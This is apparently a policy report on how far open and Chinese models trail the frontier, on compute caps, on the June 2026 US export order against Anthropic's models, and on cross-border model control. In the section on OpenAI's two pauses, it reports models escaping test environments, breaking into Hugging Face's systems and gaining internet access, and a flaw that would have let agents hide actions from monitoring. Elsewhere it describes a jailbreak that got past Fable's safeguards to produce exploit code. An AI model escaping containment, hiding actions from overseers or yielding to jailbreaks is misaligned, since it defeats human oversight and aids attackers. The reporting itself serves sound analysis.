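Unlike total compute, frontier capability is a maximum, so if the leading developer stops, the length of the delay depends on how far behind its followers are. If the leader also withdraws its current model, customers can still use the next developer's best model. When Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models in June 2026, customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

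### How far behind the followers are

One way to estimate a follower's lag is to find when any developer first reached the score of its new model. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, which runs to early August 2026, shows how often the lead changes. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Google passed it a little over three months later with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI retook the lead after 23 days. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro, which was then 47 days old, and OpenAI led again in September with GPT-6 Astra. Google has fallen behind on this measure. Its best model in the table, from February 2026, scored 154.6, a level OpenAI had passed in December.

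Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also gives an October 2025 estimate of around three months. The gap in capability scores averaged 8 points in 2026, which would take almost seven months to close at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. That is longer than the four-month lag partly because closed models improved unusually fast over the winter, from 155 in mid-December to nearly 162 in late April. An open-weight developer improving at the usual pace would therefore need more than four months to catch a leader that had stopped improving.

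Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag overlaps with that of open-weight models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a level GPT-5.4 Pro had passed in early March. That makes the lag a little over four months, but the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the lag could be anywhere from under three months to more than seven.

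The choice of test affects the estimated gap between open and closed models as much as statistical error does. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that it matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests. On the ECI it scored 152, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed almost seven months earlier. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to any single figure because it hides which abilities open models have and which they lack.

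The next table uses the ECI to estimate the effect of a stop at the start of August 2026. It lists the best released model from the developers still working and converts the gap between that model's score and Fable 5's 162.5 into time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developers that stop | Best model from the rest | ECI score | Time to reach 162.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 | 3 weeks |
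| Anthropic and OpenAI | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 157.3 | 4.4 months |
| All American developers | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 157.3 | 4.4 months |
| All American developers and Moonshot | Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 156.4 | 5.2 months |
| All American and Chinese developers | Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral, France) | 142.5 | 17 months |

Once OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped, a stop by every other American developer would have added no further delay. China's developers make by far the largest difference, and the last row probably understates it. Mistral's best score has risen by only about 7 points a year since May 2025, and at that pace it would need nearly three years. These figures are rough because they leave out unreleased models, and because errors of two or three points in the scores could change any of the short gaps by several months.

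### Cyber tasks and the Kimi K3 assessment

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters most for abilities that could do harm, because defenders can use it to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag for hacking. It compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the main simulated network, it got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

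AISI trusts the network result less, since it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. It also cautions against projecting the narrower gap forward. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had matched only the models before them. In October Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The gap may have widened after the April jumps, but Epoch AI uses a different index, so the two estimates don't establish a trend.

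Kimi K3 appeared three months after those jumps. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights. They used two tests:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
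- "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step is better evidence than the number of completed attacks. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so Kimi K3 wasn't compared with the versions that customers get. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the agencies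 ran only some of their tests, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 comes from ExploitBench alone.

The assessment puts Kimi K3 clearly between the previous best open-weight model and the closed frontier. It gives no lag for the final stage of exploitation, because nobody can measure that lag until a follower reaches the same level. A follower may have done so soon afterwards. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for about $1,000 each. Moonshot had by then released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Anyone with enough chips can now run the model without Moonshot's monitoring.

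### What a stop would do to the followers

Trailing AI developers have used far fewer chips to keep up with the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. The essay argues that a developer with a tenth of the compute probably can't close the gap just by inventing better methods, because rich laboratories also have good researchers and can run more experiments.

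Copying the leader is more promising. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But a follower that learns how a model works must still test the method and train a new model, which may take months, and the leader can copy the follower in return. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, favours the follower more. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it reduces the compute needed across a broad range of abilities by several-fold, but less than ten-fold. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude.

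Both kinds of help depend on the leading developers continuing to advance. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, Chinese developers could keep distilling the two companies' existing models until they had nearly matched them, but would then have to advance on their own with much less compute. After that, the frontier would probably rise more slowly than 14 points a year, so the stop would have an effect beyond the months in the table.

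Competitors could undo this by taking over the leaders' chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and if the two companies stopped, the owners would look for other customers. Export controls would make it hard for Chinese developers to get the chips, but Google, Meta or xAI could. One of them might then have enough compute to overtake the two that stopped. A government could prevent that by stopping all American developers.

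### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, after its models escaped from environments meant to contain them. In July, several models got out of a test environment that OpenAI had believed was isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August.

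Rivals kept releasing models between mid-July and early August: Kimi K3 (Moonshot), Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google), Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) and Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba). None of them scored above Fable 5, so no rival raised the frontier in those weeks. The pause also had no visible effect on the ECI, which rose by 16 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra in September 2026. That is about 15 points a year, slightly faster than its trend. This is weak evidence about the effect of pausing, because OpenAI had probably done much of the work on Astra before July.

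The second pause was broader and shorter. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* describes it as OpenAI's second in three months. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. The company resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to its statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

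During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access blocked. It adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes.

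The ECI can't show whether such a short pause changed anything, because eleven days of progress amount to 0.4 points, while the 90% interval for Fable 5 alone is 6.4 points wide.

The pauses do show that a leading developer can halt its most advanced training at short notice and keep it halted until it has made repairs. They are weak evidence of whether one would hold back if it had much to lose. Eleven days is less than half the shortest time it took one leading laboratory to overtake another in the year before. Astra's lead over Anthropic's best model in September was about seven weeks, so OpenAI could pause without expecting to lose its place. OpenAI was also trying to secure its systems, not to slow AI development, so neither pause was an attempt at steering.

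### Raising the frontier

A single developer can raise the frontier of AI capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6 on the ECI, while no earlier model had scored above 130. Since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. DeepSeek took a little over four months to pass o1-mini, with a model that Epoch AI thinks may have needed a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's larger o1.

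The difference between 14 and 6 points overstates OpenAI's effect, because developers shifted effort from other models to reasoning models once they saw that these worked, and someone else might have found the method a few months later. Still, the episode shows that a single laboratory can advance the frontier by the equivalent of several months' progress, and that its rivals then spread the gain.

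The same amount of money and chips doesn't reliably produce the same capability. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but GPT-5 came out four weeks later and scored about 3 points higher. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within about a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated compute. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but did not have the best model in the summer of 2026.

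A government that wants faster progress at the frontier therefore has to choose which developer to help. Supplying chips to the leading developer advances the frontier fairly directly. If the chips go to a developer in fifth place, such as a national champion, the frontier advances only if that developer overtakes the four ahead of it, although the country's own capability may increase a great deal.

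### Whether limits on compute would limit progress in methods

Developers also improve their models through better methods, which cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold a year. A limit on compute therefore becomes less effective over time unless it also slows the research that produces those methods. Barnett (2025) tested whether a limit would slow that research in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

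Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 methods used to pretrain two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He used the paper that introduced each method to estimate how many operations the experiments took (in FLOP) and how fast the hardware was (in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations a second). He then asked which methods researchers could still have developed under a FLOP cap, which limits the operations an actor may perform in a given period, and under a hardware cap, which limits the computing speed it may own or use at once.

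Some of the methods show why the caps have different effects. FlashAttention speeds up one of the transformer's main calculations, and ZeRO lets developers spread the training of a large model over many chips.

| Method | Operations in the experiments (FLOP) | Speed of the hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 |

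Barnett counts an H100 as about 1,000 TFLOP/s. A cap of eight H100s would have allowed the transformer and FlashAttention but not ZeRO, which needed the equivalent of 50. A cap on total FLOP would not have blocked ZeRO, because its inventors could test it without training whole models. A quarter of the 36 methods needed a negligible number of operations.

Even a strict FLOP cap, set at the training compute of GPT-2 (a 2019 model), would have barred only about half of the methods, and so would a strict hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. He concludes the same about American export controls, because China and other rivals already have enough chips for this kind of research.

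Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps at large scale. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, which suggests that the missing part is large. Barnett also could not include the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or anything developers do after pretraining. He gives every method equal weight, but if most of the gains came from a few methods that took a lot of compute to develop, a cap that blocked half of the methods on his list could have prevented much more than half of the progress.

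Another omission biases the result in the opposite direction. Researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully, stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for methods that take little compute to develop, so some of the barred half might have appeared anyway.

Among methods that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations required has grown 2.5-fold a year and the hardware speed required has grown 2.1-fold, while hardware speed per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold. If this continues, the typical method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. A cap at that level could slow research and would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

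Barnett's result leaves room for a compute limit to slow the frontier itself. Suppose that the compute used in frontier training grows 4.5-fold a year and that better methods multiply its effect by three, so that effective compute grows 13.5-fold. A cap that stopped the growth in training compute and did nothing to research would leave threefold growth. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the pace falls to:

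ln(3)/ln(13.5) = 0.42

of what it was, or about 6 ECI points a year instead of 14. If the cap also halved the rate at which methods improve, about 3 points a year would remain. The logarithmic assumption is only an approximation. But it suggests that a limit on training compute could cut the pace of the frontier by more than half, provided that it applied to every developer near the frontier. It could not bring the pace to zero.

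### From the best model to the models in use

Even while the frontier stands still, changes in price, computing capacity and adoption can raise or lower deployed capability.

Followers' models trail the frontier in capability, but they can be much cheaper to use. AISI found that an attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A user whose tasks the cheaper model can do gets more than forty times as much work for the same money. A developer sets the price of its own closed model, and a government can subsidise or tax it. Neither has that control over an open-weight model, because any company with chips can offer it and competition keeps the price close to the cost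 of running it.

Computing capacity limits how much anyone can use the best models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. It also estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommender systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models.

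The owners of data centres could therefore give frontier models more capacity without any new chips. xAI has agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another. In Epoch AI's simplest projection, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the world total. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

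A shortage of data centre capacity does less to restrict the use of older AI abilities, because people can eventually use them without a data centre. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Adoption depends mostly on the organisations that might use AI. Whichever model they choose, a hospital has to change how its staff work and a bank has to satisfy its regulator. Governments have more direct influence over adoption than over frontier capability, because they write the rules for medicine, finance and hiring, buy software for their own offices and pay to train workers. If Ding is right that wide adoption decides which countries gain most from a technology, these measures may matter more to a country than whether its best laboratory is two months ahead or behind.

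Developers of closed models can also choose their customers, watch for misuse and ban accounts. They can keep an ability out of use by not releasing it. But once an open-weight model has the same ability, people they refused can use that model instead. For hacking, recent estimates suggest that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months. Regulators can still forbid banks to use such a model, but criminals will ignore the ban.

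## Whether governments can control models that cross borders

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse foreign customers, and the developer's government can order it to. Models and their abilities also cross borders in other ways that are harder to stop and reverse.

| Route | Who could stop it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use through an app or API | The developer, cloud companies that resell the model, and the governments with authority over them | Yes for future use, but customers keep the outputs they already have |
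| Download of open weights | The developer before release, or its government if the law allows | No. Hosting sites can delete the files, but existing copies keep working |
| Theft of weights | The developer, through its security | No, once the thief has made copies |
| Distillation | The developer, if it recognises the accounts and closes them | No. The developer can withhold further outputs, but the new model keeps what it has learned |

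A government has little power to keep foreign models out of its country. It can block a foreign company's website and forbid its own agencies to use a model, but it will rarely know that someone is running a downloaded copy on a private server.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use, and its safeguards included smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to defend computer systems.

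Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a jailbreak for Fable, meaning a way of wording requests that gets past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version of what followed, given by the former White House AI czar David Sacks. In that version, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

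On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

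The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), it also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. On 30 June it withdrew the order, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

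The order worked as pressure on an American company. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its compute for testing.

The order probably did much less to keep this ability from foreigners. Anthropic found that three less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. One of the three was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that the order didn't cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that, if Anthropic's findings are right, the order didn't improve security and pushed users towards models that no American authority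 can patch, monitor or switch off. It says officials should show that an ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models before they restrict an American model.

Anthropic had a stake in the results of its tests, however, and the vulnerabilities were simple. A weaker model can match Fable on easy flaws and still fail on hard ones, so the tests don't establish how much the jailbreak would have helped a skilled attacker. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

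### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that certain exports need a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had fairly regularly sent chip companies such letters about particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

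The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

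Neither ground easily justifies the letter. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify any such item. An API customer also receives only the model's answers, not the model itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export control bureau, BIS, did not treat remote use of software as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it. The provision on military intelligence concerns countries such as China and Russia, but the letter also shut out Canadians and Britons.

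Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible but thinks it depends on what the government meant to control. Model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the flaw. Some outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, could arguably count as controlled technology. To use those outputs to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block them, which was the point in dispute.

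Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later. The BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access regulates the supply of chips to foreign data centres, not the use of American models, so it does not settle the question.

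### The 2025 rule on weights

The government had tried a different approach in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey describe in *Sovereign by necessity?* The rule is best known for its caps on chips, but it also placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment. BIS never enforced the rule.

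The 2025 rule had a published threshold and applied to every developer that crossed it. It covered copies of weights but did not cover API customers or open-weight models. The June letter applied to one company, had no published criteria, made no exception for allies at first, and covered all use by foreigners. The 2025 rule targeted the more serious loss, since a country that obtains the weights can run the model indefinitely.

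It might have changed little in practice. Developers of closed models already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. Requiring a licence doesn't itself stop theft, although a government can make good security a condition of getting one. A threshold based on training compute also misses models that use distillation to reach similar abilities with less compute.

### Where the users went

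Fable's nearest substitutes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's older models, were American, but critics of the order expected users to switch to other countries' models. The Washington research institute CEPA argued that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggested that governments might turn to Chinese AI.

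Usage data doesn't confirm this. OpenRouter is an American marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens its American users requested in August 2026 came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Hindustan Times reported that the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. But Chinese models were already much cheaper, and Moonshot had released the more capable Kimi K3 in July. Without figures from before the order, nobody can tell how much of this use the order caused. Any lasting effect would probably appear later, as companies and governments renewed their contracts.

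### Chinese models in American companies

China's government and developers have made open release a strategy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen in March 2026. The paper describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users.

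In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into American companies that use such models. According to Yeni Şafak, their November report found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support; that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot; and that DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. The report did not establish that any of this had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data.

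All three companies gave commercial reasons for their choices, including price, speed and performance. Airbnb also told Reuters that it runs mostly American models and that its few Chinese ones run only through approved American providers, which keeps data from Chinese entities. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the files.

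Uren finds the report vague about security because it warns of hidden risks that ordinary tests might miss, which could be true of any AI system. He thinks the larger danger is that American developers lose the market to Chinese models that are good enough and far cheaper. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. At that ratio, a company could cut its API bill from $3 million to $100,000 by switching, although a Chinese model might need more tokens or attempts for the same task.

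The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and government contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without one, a customer may not know that a tool like Cursor's is built on a Chinese model. Congress had enacted none of these recommendations by late November. A similar procurement ban, the No Adversarial AI Act, was introduced in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*.

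The government probably has the most control through procurement, because it writes the contracts. Even there it has trouble following its own warnings. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

A general ban would be much harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, says a ban might violate the First Amendment's protection of speech because the weights are freely available online. It could also harm start-ups that depend on the models. In July 2026 a group writing for 179 founders and companies asked the government to distinguish between services that Chinese companies operate and published weights that American companies run themselves.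 Woodward and Rogoyski report that Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta joined a separate statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington. These positions match the companies' interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to free models.

The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy have discussed a milder measure that would require companies using Chinese models to say so on their websites. Officials hope embarrassment will discourage a practice they are reluctant to forbid. The requirement might deter a consumer brand that uses few Chinese models and has good alternatives. It would be less likely to deter a software company whose prices depend on cheap tokens, and its effect could fade if disclosures became so common that customers stopped noticing them.

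Several of the committees' other proposals would expand the supply of American open-weight models instead of restricting Chinese ones. American companies already offer such models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but the committees conclude that American developers don't yet match Chinese developers on price and performance. A competitive American model could reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States without anyone monitoring private servers. But it would increase the total movement of models across borders, because foreigners could download it too.

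### The distillation dispute

American officials also accuse Chinese developers of training their models partly on the outputs of American ones. This practice, called distillation, is often legitimate, as when a company trains a small, cheap model on the answers of its own large one. The chairmen object to developers who use fraudulent accounts or networks of intermediaries to get around a company's access rules, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

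The accusations grew more specific during 2026. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, spoke of theft on an "industrial scale". According to the House Homeland Security Committee, he said in July that Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale, and that it had trained models on advanced systems it was not authorised to have. Three American security agencies warned about such practices in September. China's embassy said that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology.

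OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information that could help them recognise the accounts involved. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a draft law that would have the government identify offenders and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, but by November the administration had not punished any Chinese AI company over distillation.

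Better detection could slow the next copy, but sanctions would come too late for models already published. Sanctions could stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its API, but it is less clear how they would apply to a company that has downloaded the weights and runs them without paying anyone.

According to the House report, American data-labelling companies also sell training data to Chinese laboratories, which is currently legal. The US government could restrict those sales more easily than it could detect disguised API customers, because the sellers are in the United States.

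### Rules in China and companies' own blocks

China regulates foreign models mainly when they are offered as services to the public. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services in China to follow content rules. Many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Measures largely do not cover use inside a company or laboratory.

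American developers also choose to block Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies outside China that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. The distillation dispute suggests that some requests still get through. The blocks are enough to keep an ordinary Chinese business from relying on Claude, but a determined laboratory needs only some of its requests to succeed.

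Chinese models may also become harder to obtain. According to Outlook India, CNBC reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to its leading models. Beijing has much more control over the spread of these models than Washington does, because it could order Moonshot or Alibaba not to publish their next weights, leaving American companies with nothing new to download. It would lose the influence that comes with wide adoption, so it might do this only if it thought the models were too dangerous or too valuable to share.

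### States without frontier developers

Woodward and Rogoyski ask what this means for countries that build no frontier models. They cite an index from a Washington research institute and report that the United States and China control about 90% of the compute used for frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked models. Other countries depend on access that a foreign government can withdraw without notice.

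They think the dependence matters most for cyber defence. Attackers can misuse commercial accounts or run open-weight models after training the safeguards out of them. Defenders in a country that has lost access to the best closed models may then have only weaker tools against attacks that use near-frontier models. This danger is mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

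A government that restores access selectively can also ask for something in return. In June 2026 Washington restored access to chosen partners first. The United Arab Emirates had already accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. Satellite navigation is a precedent for how allies may respond to dependence on Washington. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, despite being allied with it for decades, built its own system, Galileo.

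Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, sees the June order as probably a security matter in need of better governance rather than a warning to allies, and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The motive affects how often such orders are likely, but it matters less to a European hospital deciding whether to build on an American model, because the model was switched off regardless. If developers learn to check nationality quickly, the next order could spare American users, and officials might find such an order easier to issue.

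Nearly all these countries are unable to train a frontier model of their own. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that a government instead store the weights of good open models and own enough chips to run them for essential services, which they estimate would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. The chips are needed because large models take up so much memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s and leave no room for processing requests. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. At the H100's release price, 64 would cost about $2.2 million. A government could easily afford that, but serving a whole country's ministries would cost many times as much.

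With such a reserve, a cut-off does a country much less harm. A country that lost every American model in August 2026 could still have run Kimi K3, which was about four and a half months behind the frontier. The loss would have been greater in some fields. In the July tests, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage of exploiting a software flaw, and defenders who needed that capability had no open substitute at the time.

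The power to cut off a service therefore falls short of control over the movement of models across borders. The US government can decide which foreigners use American models, make others wait some months for the same abilities, and use the threat of a cut-off to bargain. But it can't keep near-frontier models out of a country that has the chips to run them as long as a capable developer elsewhere publishes its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even a control that eventually fails can do real harm while it lasts, and that the gap in ability won't necessarily be small.

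The gap would grow if Beijing also stopped its developers from publishing and nobody else replaced them. Countries would keep the weights they had stored, but those models wouldn't improve by themselves. If the frontier kept its recent pace, a country that relied on Kimi K3 would be more than sixteen months behind after a year. Together, the two governments could hold back most new models, though neither could do it alone. They couldn't take back models already on other people's servers.

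## Whether a joint limit could be verified and would hold

Governments that agree to limit training runs or chips each need to know whether the others are complying. Public estimates of compute are too rough for this, and a state that plans to cheat won't publish honest figures. Inspection is the obvious solution, but inspectors may learn things the host country has good reason to hide.

### Why arms control is rare

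Rival states could save a great deal of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal where the inspected country is weak, and the inspecting state may then prefer to exploit that knowledge. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

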